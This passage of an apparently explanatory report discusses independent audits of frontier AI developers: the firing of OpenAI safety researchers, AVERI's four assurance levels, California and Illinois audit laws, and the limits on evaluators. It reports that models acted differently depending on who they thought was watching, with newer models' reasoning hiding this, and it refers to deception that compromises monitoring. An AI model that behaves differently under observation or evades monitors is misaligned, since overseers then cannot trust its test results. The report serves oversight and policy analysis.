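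Evaluators also need a developer's employees to be willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing.

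The NPR report *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) gives the other accounts. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing company secrets. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

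OpenAI denies that it fires people for raising concerns. It says all three researchers broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond work with an outside evaluator. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) gives the company's reason as a "significant breach of trust". Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

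An outsider cannot tell from these accounts who is right. One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, has not come true so far. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors, although Mother Jones notes that the work will be narrower than METR had proposed.

Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other employees from speaking to outsiders. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. An evaluation contract could reduce that fear by listing what employees may share. It could also require the developer to provide written reasons and a hearing led by someone outside the company before punishing anyone for talking to an evaluator.

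### Levels of assurance

Evaluators' terms vary so much that "independently assessed" can refer to very different assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper comes from a project led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief.

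| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months, mainly testing one system from outside and relying on company statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months, with internal records, staff interviews and a sample of the company's own tests to repeat | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas they didn't sample | $1 million or more |
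| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, with access to all models and continuous monitoring | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous, with several audit teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are rough. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

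For the chat assistant, an AAL-1 auditor could try some requests and read the developer's account of the test. An AAL-2 auditor could also repeat a sample of the tests and confirm that customers get the version the testers attacked. If the developer were suspected of running a second, secret version, even AAL-2 would not be enough.

On this scale, Transluce's pilot looks closer to AAL-1, although it includes some internal safety documents. Apollo's four months of work, with training data and staff interviews, is closer to AAL-2. The label matters because a reader who mistakes AAL-1 for AAL-3 will assume that the auditors looked for deception.

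AVERI calls itself a think tank and isn't seeking audit customers. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, and several contributors to the proposal work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo and Transluce. Those organisations could gain from a larger market for audits, so developers and governments should get their own estimates of the costs and benefits.

### From promises to law

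A developer can change voluntary terms whenever it negotiates a new contract. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that changing this requires a legal mandate. NPR reported at the time that no such mandate existed. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly independent audits, but only from 2028.

In September, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that would check whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bills. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act also includes such organisations. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom helped draft it, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their customers.

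Courts can also settle disputes, and unlike an invited evaluator, a court can order a company to hand over records. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### Whether evaluators are ready

The main argument for outside assessment is that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own work. Publishing more information can't fully replace it, because some of the evidence is legitimately secret and needs expert interpretation. Outsiders also think of different tests. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models.

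But there may not be enough evaluators. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, but it still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. By that standard, a small non-profit could not audit a leading developer alone, but it could still check one claim, such as whether customers get the same version that the testers attacked.

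More access could also make evaluators less independent. Chiodo worries that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with employees will find it harder to criticise them. Yet he says that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Rotating evaluators would help preserve their independence, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

The methods are also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise results beyond the specific settings of a test. Transluce found that models behaved differently depending on who they thought was talking to them, and tended to be more cautious with AI company employees. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows when they have recognised someone.

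Evaluators also depend on AI to read the records. METR and Redwood had so much material on the Hugging Face attack that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Others therefore need a way to challenge an evaluator's verdict too, and evaluators need to keep enough of the records for someone else to repeat the analysis.

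A legal mandate will not help much if it covers the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. A company could, for instance, pass a yearly audit of its paperwork and cite it in court after a disaster. Lawmakers could make that harder by requiring every audit report to list what the auditors asked to see and didn't get.
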